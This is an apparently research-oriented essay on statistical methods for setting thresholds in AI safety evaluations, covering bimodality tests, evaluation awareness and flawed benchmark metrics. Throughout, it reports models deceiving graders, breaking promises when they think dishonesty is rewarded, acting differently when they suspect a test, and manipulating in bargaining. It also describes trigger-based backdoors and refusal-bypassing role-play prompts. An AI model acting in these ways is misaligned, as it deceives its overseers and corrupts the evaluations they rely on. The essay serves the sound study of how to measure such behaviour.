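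But lack of ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, had a similar neutral rate of 55%, and Sol's rate of 2% shows that a model can do these tasks honestly. A tester could ask the agent afterwards what the current facts are. If it correctly states facts that its report left out, the omission is less likely to be a mistake.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses different instructions to distinguish deception from false statements caused by an ambiguous task. In one scenario, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. In separate runs, the seller gets no special instruction or is told to lie, to be honest, or to succeed at all costs. If the seller still makes false statements when told to be honest, confusion about the task is a more likely cause than a wish to win.

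Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that some apparent scheming is a model's attempt to give safety researchers the interesting results they seem to want. They told several models that they were deployed, then asked the models whether they were being evaluated. The models still classified 15% to 55% of the interactions as evaluations, depending on the model and the prompt's writing style. Prompts written in the style of an AI researcher raised that share by 13 to 27 percentage points.

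Baek and colleagues argue that a scheming model should behave well when it suspects a test, so misbehaviour when it does suspect one suggests another cause. I find this only partly convincing. A model that classifies 15% of interactions as evaluations takes the other 85% for real use, and a schemer could be misbehaving in those. The researchers also acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might ignore evidence of a test if it considers that evidence unreliable.

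Suspicion can also distort the results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave more if it thinks the scenario is simulated, but less if it realises the test is about alignment. Most of the models in those experiments considered, in a majority of runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

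Comparing two conditions cancels out the effect of the model's suspicion only if the model is equally suspicious in both and the suspicion affects its behavior in the same way. That is unlikely when one condition adds a convenient affair or a threat of shutdown, because these additions make the scenario look contrived. The tester should therefore measure suspicion in each condition and could try to reduce it in both.

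The wording of the prompt matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a particular marker far more often when the prompt indicates an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, probably because a deployed model can still be evaluated. Baek and colleagues' deployment prompt may have failed to reassure their models for the same reason.

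### From a difference to a threshold

The late o3 checkpoint's 78-point difference measures how strongly its promise-keeping depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. It doesn't establish how much deception is too much, because a model that broke its promise 95% of the time under both beliefs would have a difference of zero, the same as a model that never broke it.

The harm also depends on how often the model thinks that dishonesty pays. If w is the share of situations in which it believes the grader rewards finishing the task over honesty, then

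late checkpoint's rate = 9% + 78% × w

early checkpoint's rate = 24% + 16% × w

The two rates are equal when w is about 24%. Below that, the late checkpoint breaks fewer promises than the early one, although its difference is almost five times as large. At w = 10%, the rates are about 17% for the late checkpoint and 26% for the early one. These figures are only illustrative, because the documents themselves changed both checkpoints' behaviour and real situations vary far more than one coding task. To set a limit on the difference, a developer would need to estimate w for the model's actual work and decide how many broken promises are acceptable there.

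## Do scores fall into two groups?

A threshold is easiest to defend if models fall into two groups, with hardly any scoring in between. A calibration experiment can't show that they do, because the tester chose which models to include. If ten models know a great deal of virology and ten know none, their scores will probably be bimodal (have two peaks), but the middle is empty only because the tester left out models that know some virology.

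Psychologists call groups created by how a sample was chosen "institutional pseudotaxa". (A taxon is a real category, as opposed to a stretch of a continuous scale.) *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers can produce them by accident, either by combining two distinct samples or by picking two subgroups from one sample and dropping everyone else. Pooling cases where an intervention switched the property on with cases where it is off combines two distinct samples by design.

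Better evidence comes from models not chosen for being extreme, from repeated runs of the same training, or from interventions applied at several strengths.

### When two groups make one peak

Two real groups don't always produce two peaks. Suppose on-cases and off-cases are equally common, and the scores of each form a bell curve with the same SD. The combined distribution has two peaks only if

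difference between the means > 2 × SD

*Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a short proof that the sum of two bell curves with the same height and width has two peaks only if their means are more than two SDs apart. A bell curve bends downwards within one SD of its mean and upwards farther out. If the means are more than two SDs apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint between them, so their sum dips there. If the means are closer than that, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, and the sum has its only peak there.

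| Distance between the means | Peaks | Depth of the dip | Errors in each group at the best threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | One | None | 30.9% | 0.76 |
| 2 SDs | One | None | 15.9% | 0.92 |
| 3 SDs | Two | 36% | 6.7% | 0.98 |
| 4 SDs | Two | 73% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| 5 SDs | Two | 91% | 0.6% | 0.9998 |

When the group means are exactly two SDs apart, the best threshold misclassifies 15.9% of each group. But the test scores a random on-case above a random off-case 92% of the time, so a test can be useful even when its scores form a single peak.

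The same arithmetic applies to the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested. If the scores for lies and honest replies form bell curves with equal SDs, the Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.91 on prompted lies puts their means about 1.9 SDs apart. A histogram of equal numbers of each would have one peak, even though the probe classified most of them correctly.

Human height has a single broad peak even though it combines two known groups, men and women. Schilling and colleagues show this using height because it is the standard classroom example of a distribution with two peaks. In a US survey of people in their twenties, men averaged 69.3 inches (SD 2.92) and women 64.1 inches (SD 2.75). The means are 5.2 inches apart, but they would need to be about 6.1 inches apart to produce two peaks.

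A histogram of model scores can have two peaks even if the scores don't fall into two groups. Photographs of students lined up by height often show two peaks, partly because some students seem to have rounded their heights up to six feet. Chance also matters, since a 1914 photograph shows two peaks among 175 students even though all were men and were measured in stocking feet.

A second peak is even harder to see when one group is small. If the smaller group makes up 30% of the scores, the means must be about 2.7 SDs apart for a second peak to appear. By the same calculation, a 5% group needs a gap of about 3.6 SDs. Models with a dangerous property may well be rare, so they could form a distinct group and still show up only as a slight bulge in one tail.

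### Tests for hidden groups

Hartigan's dip test formally checks for more than one peak. The tester plots the share of models that score at or below each value, then finds the single-peaked distribution whose curve comes closest to the plot. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the two curves. A dip larger than chance would usually produce in a sample of that size is evidence of more than one peak. The test can miss two groups that together form a single peak, so it should find no evidence of a second peak in a large sample of accurately measured heights, even if the sample includes both men and women.

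A mixture model can detect groups that share a peak. The tester fits the scores once with a single bell curve and once with a weighted sum of two, then compares the fits. Frankland and Zumbo (2009), in *Quantifying Bimodality Part 2*, describe a likelihood ratio test for this comparison:

test statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood with two curves − log-likelihood with one curve)

Two bell curves always fit at least as well as one because they have five adjustable numbers instead of two, so the improvement is evidence of two groups only if it is larger than chance would explain. But two bell curves also fit a single lopsided group better than one curve does. Benchmark scores tend to be lopsided near 0% and 100%, so a tester could easily find two groups that don't exist.

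Paul Meehl, who wrote the 1955 paper on construct validity with Cronbach, later developed *taxometric* methods with colleagues. These look for groups in the way several measures vary together. In a procedure called MAXCOV, the researcher sorts people by their score on one test, cuts the ranking into slices, and calculates the covariance between two other tests within each slice. If there are two groups, and the tests are unrelated within each group, then

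covariance in a slice = P × (1 − P) × D₁ × D₂

Here P is the share of the slice that belongs to the first group, and D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the two groups' average scores on the other two tests. If these differences are 20 and 30 points, the covariance is zero in a slice with only one group, 54 when one group makes up 10% of the slice, and 150 when the groups are evenly mixed. Plotted across slices, the covariance therefore has a hump in the middle if there are two groups, but is typically flat if the property is continuous.

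Researchers used to judge these plots by eye. Since 2007, most have simulated two comparison datasets, one with categories and one with a continuous property, and measured which the real data resemble more:

fit index = distance from the continuous simulation / (distance from the continuous simulation + distance from the categorical simulation)

An index above 0.55 supports categories, one below 0.45 supports a continuous property, and anything in between is ambiguous. Haslam and colleagues collected 317 findings that used the index, on subjects from depression to religious belief. Of these, 16.7% supported categories, 75.7% supported a continuous property and 7.6% were ambiguous. Among findings that did not use the index, 57.8% supported categories, but Haslam and colleagues think many of those are spurious. The best remaining candidates for real categories include autism and problem gambling,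 but independent researchers had replicated most of them only once.

This record provides little direct evidence about language models, which don't develop as people do. But it shows that researchers readily find categories when they judge plots by eye, and it is a reason to assume a continuum until somebody shows otherwise.

Applying taxometrics to models would also be difficult. The median study in the review had a sample of about 965, and nobody has that many independent models. Larger models tend to do better on every test, so test scores would be correlated within each group, and the formula above would not hold.

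### One model, many scenarios

A tester can get far more data by asking the narrower question of whether the scenarios given to a single model fall into two groups. A model that misbehaves in half its conversations might do so every time in half the scenarios and never in the others, or half the time in every scenario. The tester can distinguish these possibilities by running each scenario several times. With 50 scenarios and five runs of each, a model of the first kind gives the same result all five times in every scenario, while a model of the second kind does so in only about three.

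Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times with Bloom, their tool for building behavioural tests. Some scenarios reliably produced the behaviour and some reliably failed to, while those with intermediate average scores varied from run to run. They found the same pattern when they compared five variants of each of ten basic scenarios.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Bloom's scores run from 1 to 10, so a scenario's scores can't spread out much if their average is close to either end:

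largest possible SD = √((average − 1) × (10 − average))

The spread can be at most 4.5 when the average is 5.5, but only about 2.1 when the average is 9.5. Scenarios with averages near the extremes would therefore look steadier than those in the middle even if they didn't form two groups. Evidence for two groups would have to come from a count showing that few averages fall in the middle, which a plot of spread against average doesn't provide.

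If most scenarios were all-or-nothing, a model's overall rate would mainly reflect how many triggering scenarios the tester included. A 30% threshold, for example, would then mean something different for each new set of scenarios.

The judge can also create peaks. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures how far a set of scores is from having one peak by finding the least added probability needed to fill in the valleys. Suppose a judge gives three neighbouring scores probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. Raising the middle one to 30% removes the valley, and the added 10 points are about 9% of the new total of 110. Finer scales produced more peaks. The researchers attribute much of the extreme result on their finest scale to the judge model's bias toward certain number tokens.

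*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that when GPT-5-mini had to score answers between 6.2 and 7.2, it gave exactly 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. The judge seems biased toward round numbers, so a tester who finds two peaks in a judge's scores should check whether they remain when the scale or judge changes.

A simpler check is to move the cut-off and recalculate the results. If few replies score between two cut-offs, each model's rate should barely change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recalculates at five cut-offs from 10 to 50 to see whether models keep the same order. That doesn't establish a gap, because the order could stay the same while all the rates rise together.

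### The same training, many times

Repeated training runs can show whether a *property* divides into two outcomes, because the tester controls the training but doesn't choose the result. This evidence grew out of an older dispute, which began in 2022 when some researchers reported that certain abilities appear abruptly once models reach a particular size. In 2023, others argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make a small, steady improvement look sudden. For example, a model that gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right independently 90% of the time gets the whole answer right only 1.5% of the time. At 99% per digit, the figure is 67%.

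Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. One task was adding numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others failed, and few fell in between. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

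They then replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the model's highest loss on any single digit. The runs still fell into clusters, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't fully explain the clustering.

To try this on a language model, Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters, to random values. They retrained it on news mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, almost every run scored near zero. With 10%, the runs split into a cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the score for guessing. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher.

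The split at 10% also appeared in a continuous measure of loss (dip test, p < 0.001). But the loss on the training text had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so random variation in training doesn't necessarily produce clusters.

However, the two clusters mainly separate models that had learned to answer with a letter from models that hadn't, though some models in the upper cluster had also recovered a little knowledge. A threshold between the clusters would detect familiarity with the test format, the same side effect that makes quiz-trained models poor on-cases for biology. These clusters are the best evidence of two peaks in a language model's test scores, but they aren't evidence that models' knowledge falls into two distinct levels.

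Scores split more cleanly on a grammar task. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules, one correct for English and one based on word order. When the models had six layers and the training text mostly favoured the correct rule, most runs scored 100% on new sentences and some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%. Scores for a disposition might split similarly if two strategies both fit the training data, such as being honest and pleasing the grader. This is speculation, because nobody has trained a frontier model with 80 different seeds to test it.

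Splits like these would make it risky to rely on a single training run as the on-case. Suppose training gives a model the property 30% of the time. The chance that three runs all lack it would be 34%, and a tester would need nine runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one that has it. The manipulation check has to cover every run, because the result for one run is weak evidence about the others.

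Research on *emergent misalignment* is more closely related to safety. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as code with security holes, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, as a sham intervention, on secure code, using two seeds. It measured how much worse the insecure version scored on a ten-point alignment scale.

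Two of the 12 models were significantly worse with both seeds, and three with only one. The scores don't strongly suggest a property that switches on at random. Llama 3.1 70B was worse by 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second difference was significant, but both runs may have had the same problem to different degrees. Two seeds are also far too few to show whether scores fall into two groups.

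### Comparing models that nobody altered

For capabilities, the largest comparisons put many models on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100% and passes through 50% when C equals D.

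This curve can produce two peaks from a continuous property. Suppose α × (C − D) is spread evenly from −6 to 6 across a set of models. About 63% will score below 10% or above 90%, and only 23% will score between 20% and 80%. Anyone who looked at that benchmark alone would see two groups and a convenient place for a threshold. The apparent gap would come from the benchmark, and a somewhat easier or harder benchmark would split the models at a different point.

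If models fell into real groups, their estimated capabilities would bunch together even though the formula gives each model a continuous score. The examples that Ho and colleagues list don't bunch this way. These 17 well-known models range from 1.40 for Claude 2.0 to 2.65 for GPT-5, and no two neighbouring scores are more than 0.20 apart. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so the widest gap equals roughly four months of progress. These are selected examples, so they are weak evidence about all 179 models.

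*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) extends this kind of scale to 782 models. It pulls the least certain estimates towards the average for models released at about the same time. This adjustment makes sense for a price index, but it could create clusters, so anyone testing for groups should use the unadjusted estimates.

A biology threshold is meant to detect hazardous knowledge, not general capability. If some developers filter hazardous text from their training data and others don't, released models might fall into two groups on hazardous knowledge while still varying continuously on everything else. The filtered models would then score far below the prediction from Ho and colleagues' formula on a benchmark of that knowledge. Ho and colleagues found smaller departures from the formula, such as Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images.

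It isn't even clear that models have a stable position on a single scale for deception. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six frontier models on tasks such as bargaining, debating and selling a product. When the prompt permitted manipulation, the average correlation between the models' rankings on five of the tasks was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. In *The Price of Intelligence*, the corresponding median correlation for ten capability benchmarks was 0.81.

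With six models, any one correlation could easily be off by 0.4, so the exact average means little. But if models fell into a manipulative group and an honest group, the same models should score highest across tasks, and they did not. Thresholds set on different tasks would probably pick out different models.

The study does report two clusters on one measure, the size of lies in bargaining. Two copies of a model divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each says the tokens are worth to it, and an overstatement of more than 10% counts as a lie. Among five models that reason before answering, Claude exaggerated by more than 200 points in 6% of its lies, while the other four did so in 76% to 100% of theirs.

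The rules may explain why the lies are so large. If both sides truly value the tokens at 50 and one reports honestly, the other gets 54.5 tokens by claiming 60 and 83 by claiming 250, so a model that has decided to lie has little reason to tell a small lie. The two clusters are also clusters of lies, not models, and Claude alone isn't enough to form a second group of models.

Bloom's published comparison is somewhat larger, with 16 models and four behaviours, but several of the models belong to the same families. Nobody appears to have published deception test results for enough unrelated models to make a dip test informative. Messenger's 14 models aren't suitable either, because they include some whose safety training had been deliberately removed.

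### Telling a step from a slope

A graded series includes the intermediate cases that an ordinary calibration leaves out. The tester applies the same intervention at several strengths, such as different shares of hazardous text in the training data, and trains several models at each strength. The numbers below are invented and assume four runs per strength.

| Share of hazardous text kept | Average score | Runs if the property is a slope | Runs if the property is a step |
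|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| 25% | 25 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 10, 10, 10, 70 |
| 50% | 40 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 10, 10, 70, 70 |
| 75% | 55 | 55, 55, 55, 55 | 10, 70, 70, 70 |
| 100% | 70 | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70, 70, 70, 70 |

The averages are the same for a slope and a step. Any threshold between 10 and 70 sorts the runs correctly if it is a step, but if it is a slope, setting the threshold at 40 means deciding how much is too much. A tester who trained only the models in the top and bottom rows would see the same gap in both cases.

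In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share that contained bad code or subtly wrong health advice. Misalignment appeared on their 44 test questions once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but not until 75% of the code was bad.

The change began earlier inside the model. The researchers identified a direction in the model's activations that they call the "toxic persona", because it responds strongly to text by morally dubious characters. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. That score counts only replies that a grader places above a cut-off, so replies could have been getting slightly worse without changing it. The apparent jump in the score may therefore reflect a gradual underlying change.

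The same study shows that leaving out models trained on mixed data can make scores look more clearly divided. Among models trained on entirely good or entirely bad examples, the toxic persona's activity perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models. Models trained on 5% bad data had raised activity but passed the behavioural test, so anyone setting a threshold on that activity would have to decide which side to put them on.

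The share of bad data is also a crude measure of how strong an intervention is. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), fine-tuning on one selection of 5% of the bad examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another 5% produced only 20%. Two series of runs with the same percentages could therefore show quite different patterns of scores, so a tester should draw the examples at random for each run.

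Successive checkpoints from one training run are a series that is easier to produce, but the published results seem to disagree. Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 for the first eight of 40 training steps, then a sharp rise. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment mostly rises gradually as the loss on the training data falls.

Both results can be right, because one plots misalignment against training steps and the other against loss. If the loss changes quickly over a few steps, a rise that looks gradual when plotted against loss will look sudden when plotted against steps. Schreiber and Goldstein also define the last safe checkpoint as the last one without a statistically significant decline, and a significance test gives a yes-or-no result even when the decline is gradual. For Qwen3-235B, that checkpoint was step 24 with one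 seed and step 12 with the other.

Stretching or compressing the horizontal axis can't create or remove models with intermediate scores. The tester should therefore keep adding runs where the score changes most. If 25% hazardous text gives a score of 10 and 75% gives 70, the next run should use 50%, and later runs should use percentages on either side of it. If every new run still scores near 10 or 70, the gap is probably real. If some runs score in between, there is no gap, even if the original graph looked steep.

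Two other studies described earlier provide partial series. O'Brien and colleagues' two filters gave almost the same scores, leaving most of the range between filtered and unfiltered models empty. Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 checkpoints they tested became more reward-seeking during training, and they treat the property as depending on the kind of input, "not as a global binary trait".

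Nobody appears to have published a graded series designed to place a safety threshold. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know how much of a dataset a developer has to check, and Schreiber and Goldstein wanted to know when to stop training. The computation required is a good reason not to run such a series with filtered pretraining, where every point needs a new model. It is a weaker reason with fine-tuning, since each of Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs took only 43 steps on 5,400 examples. Testing five intervention strengths with 20 seeds each would take 100 such runs, which is feasible on a small open model, although the result might not carry over to a large one.

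## What it means when no gap appears

A tester who switches a property on in some models and off in others expects a gap between the two groups' scores. If no gap appears, at least one of the tester's assumptions is wrong, but the scores alone don't show which. In their 1955 paper, Cronbach and Meehl give three interpretations of a failed prediction. The test may not measure the property, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested the prediction properly.

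In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a theory of paranoia predicts that paranoid patients will show certain signs in their Rorschach inkblot answers more often than other people. If they don't, either the signs or the theory could be at fault. Cronbach and Meehl compare the prediction to an undependable bridge, which nobody can use until one end rests on firmer ground. The investigator has to decide whether to change how the signs are interpreted or revise the theory.

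Other evidence can help with that decision. O'Brien and colleagues' retraining results are good evidence that filtering removed hazardous knowledge from their models, so a biology test that scored their filtered and unfiltered models alike would probably be flawed. For deception, testers can't prove that their on-cases are lying, and they have no trusted lie detector to check them with.

A small experiment can also miss a real difference. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a test of memory in a model that controls a robot. Altering the memory changed the outcome of 12 runs out of 196, and a sham alteration changed 9. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 4.6. Under rules fixed in advance, the result was "unresolved", a weaker conclusion than that the two alterations have the same effect.

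### Seven explanations

If the experiment was large enough, a missing gap has seven likely explanations.

| Explanation | At fault | What the tester sees | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch failed | Experiment | Both groups score like the model before the switch | Measure the property in another way, such as open-ended questions or retraining |
| The off-case already had the property | Experiment | Both groups score high | Read the off-cases' answers and run the manipulation check on them too |
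| The test is insensitive | Test | The groups differ on the manipulation check but not on the test | Try the test on a difference it ought to detect |
| Scores are at the floor or ceiling | Test | Scores pile up at one end of the scale | Use easier or harder tasks |
| Models reached the same result by different routes | Test or theory | Scores match until the wording or content changes | Change one feature of the task at a time |
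| The property is a bundle of separable traits | Theory | A gap appears on some questions but not on others | Score each trait separately and try a switch for each |
| The property is a matter of degree | Theory | The averages differ, but cases fill the range between them | Apply the switch at several strengths |

The tester should first look at the spread of scores, which takes minutes and can reveal a floor or a ceiling. The tester should then check that the on-cases and off-cases really differ, since no test can separate models that don't. If the labels are right, the tester can check whether the test detects a difference it should detect.

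It makes sense to question the idea of the property last, because someone who redefines it too early can explain away any bad result. Cronbach and Meehl allow investigators to revise a theory after a failure, for example by dividing anxiety into types, but they require new data to test the revision.

### Looking at the raw scores

A measurement fault is easiest to find when it produces an impossible result. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied how often two small models abandon a correct trivia answer when the user objects. In the first run, a judge model's verdicts were recorded as 190 correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect. The researchers had already read transcripts with wrong answers, so they knew the zero was an error. The program that collected the verdicts was searching for "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT".

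A ceiling is almost as easy to see. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, measured how safely 22 models responded to forbidden requests. With one well-known role-play prompt designed to get past refusals, 11 of the models refused every request, so the scores could not distinguish between them. Averaging the results over three such prompts left no model at the ceiling.

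When a test uses one model to question another, the questioner can create a floor effect. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which an "auditor" model plays the user and a judge grades the conversation. GPT-5, used as the auditor, drove even the safe models towards failure, and the differences between those models collapsed. A weak auditor, by contrast, puts too little pressure on the models to bring out bad behaviour.

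Gautam and colleagues also tried Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding unwanted behaviour, which scores conversations on 38 scales. In their tests, 13 scales never registered anything and another 8 registered something in fewer than 5% of conversations. A tester who picked one of these scales would have seen no gap, however different the models were.

### Checking the cases

A failed switch and an unsuitable off-case can produce similar scores. If a switch meant to add the property fails, both groups usually score low. Both score high if the off-case already had the property, as the unaltered model did for Bloom's self-promotion quirk, or if a switch meant to remove the property fails. The tester therefore needs to check each group separately.

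For behaviour that depends on a trigger, the check has to cover prompts with and without it. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained medical models to recommend lower doses for Asian patients, then tested them on cases that did or did not describe the patient as Asian. A model that recommends a low dose for everyone would look like a success on the cases with the trigger, but it would do the same without the trigger, so it would provide no case where the behaviour is switched off.

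Damage from training usually makes a gap look too wide, but it can also hide one. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined a released model with a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car. It had learned in training to answer only "yes" or "no", so it gave no reasons when an auditor asked for them. In another set of 19 organisms, a technique that reads words from a model's activations worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). A tester who finds no gap with badly damaged organisms should therefore repair them before rejecting the technique.

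### Checking the test

A *positive control* is a difference that a working test should detect. Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether a model's activations show, before it replies, that it will give in to the user. They looked for a direction in the activations that separates cases where the model switched to a wrong answer from cases where it kept its original answer. On questions not used to find the direction, the best AUROC was 0.58 for a Qwen model and 0.55 for a Llama model, both below the 0.70 they had set in advance as the minimum for a usable result.

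The researchers then used the same method to separate prompts with an objection from prompts without one, and the AUROC was 1.00 for both models. This rules out a fault that would make the method fail at everything. It is weaker evidence that the method could find a subtle signal, because an objection is visible in the text and makes the prompt longer. A positive control about as hard to detect as the target would be more convincing.

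They rightly limit their conclusion to finding no single direction of useful strength in two small models at the point just before the reply. Larger models, other parts of the network or more complex patterns could still give a different result.

Running two tests on the same cases can also locate a fault. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with copies edited to remove their refusals. Petri's "concerning" scale separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every reliable set-up. Its scale for unprompted bizarre behaviour gave AUROCs of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 for three sizes of model. The first scale's results show that the two groups differed, so a failed edit can't explain the second scale's poor results. The bizarre-behaviour scale responded to model size, so it was probably measuring something other than what the edit had changed.

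The scoring method can also make a test insensitive. Aamir and Bin Adil found that simply searching replies for the correct answer missed many cases where the model gave in. A reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the right answer while rejecting it. Using a judge model instead raised the measured rate of giving in by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

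### A good score for always answering "unsafe"

The July audit contains a clear case of a metric that hides a difference. The benchmark, R-Judge, gives a model 571 records of what AI agents did and asks it to label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines two shares:

precision = share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right

recall = share of unsafe records that the model labels "unsafe"

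F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Now consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of records that really are unsafe. Putting these into the formula gives

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690 without reading any records. Wang, Han and colleagues found that this score is higher than those of five of the 21 real models with valid results, even though all five can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance, because it gets every unsafe record right and every safe one wrong.

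F1 can also make two very different models look alike. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records and had a balanced accuracy of 0.76, so it caught about 55% of the unsafe ones. Its F1 was 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B cleared only 4% of the safe records and had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, so it must have labelled nearly everything unsafe. Its F1 also works out at about 0.70. A tester using these two models as known cases of good and bad judgement would find no gap on F1 but a 24-point gap on balanced accuracy.

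The formula also shows why an F1 threshold doesn't carry over from one test to another. The same program would score 0.89 if 80% of the records were unsafe and 0.33 if 20% were. Before scoring any models, testers can catch this problem with little effort by scoring a few programs that ignore the questions.

### The same score by different routes

If the cases and the test have passed their checks, a missing gap may mean that models without the property can produce the same result another way. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the July audit, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. A model can score as safe because it refuses or because it tries and fails. If the on-cases are competent models that refuse and the off-cases are models that try but lack the skill to finish, their scores may be close.

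*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested models on classic psychology experiments, including Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people working for the experimenter give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line and many of the real participants go along with them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never conformed when the prompt described a routine group task, but it conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer.

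Changing the content helped separate conformity based on recall of the famous experiment from a more general tendency to conform. When the experiment was named and the model was told to be agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with unfamiliar strings of symbols, as expected if it was recalling the experiment. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120b's rate fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, so its conformity was probably more general. Bose cautions that naming the experiment may also work as an instruction to conform, so the result doesn't prove that the model recognised a test.

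A tester calibrating a deception threshold could vary scenarios in the same way. If an on-case and an off-case both produce false statements, they might state the relevant facts more clearly. This should reduce false statements that come from honest mistakes, but not those intended to deceive.

### Several traits under one name

An intervention may work well and still leave most of a test's results unchanged, because it changes only one of the traits that the test combines. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) examines agreement with a user's false claims and flattery of the user, which researchers often treat as one behaviour. It compares both with agreement when the user is right, using only questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt.

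One study found a direction in the activations for each of three behaviours, agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise, and added or subtracted it while the model was answering. Strengthening agreement with false claims barely changed agreement with true ones or the amount of praise. Steering along the praise direction changed praise but had little effect on either kind of agreement. The pattern held in three models from two families.

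A gap can disappear when a score includes a component that the switch doesn't affect. Suppose a sycophancy score is the average of an agreement rate and a praise rate. The switch raises praise from 10% to 70% in every model but doesn't change agreement, which varies from 0% to 80% between models. The scores then range from 5% to 45% with the switch off and from 35% to 75% with it on, so they overlap even though the praise rates alone are 60 points apart.

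The ranking of unaltered models can also depend on which trait the tester measures. In Aamir and Bin Adil's experiment, Qwen gave in to "Are you sure?" 49.7% of the time and to an emotional appeal 37.7% of the time. For Llama, the figures were 37.8% and 52.4%. Because the two models answered somewhat different sets of questions, comparisons between them are rough. But the difference between the prompts was statistically significant within each model, so each prompt measures something narrower than a general tendency to give in to users.

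Cronbach and Meehl give an older example. A researcher examined how people tackled a naval aptitude test and found that it drew on both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Dividing a property in this way is an improvement only if it leads to new predictions that hold. Without that requirement, a tester could keep dividing the property until some subset of the questions showed a gap by chance.

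If none of these explanations fits, the property is probably a matter of degree, which the tester can confirm with a graded series of interventions.

### When a gap misleads

The same faults can create a gap even when the test doesn't measure the property. Guessable questions, damaged output and leaked training data can separate on-cases from off-cases, as earlier examples showed. Fitting a test too closely to a few cases can also produce a gap.

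In a pilot, Aamir and Bin Adil had 26 cases where Qwen gave in and 26 where it held firm, all from 13 questions. Their method found a direction that separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.81. But each case consisted of 1,536 numbers, and with so many numbers for so few cases, the method can separate almost any two groups. Cases from the same question are nearly identical, so the researchers had to hold out whole questions to test the direction, and on those the AUROC fell to 0.53.

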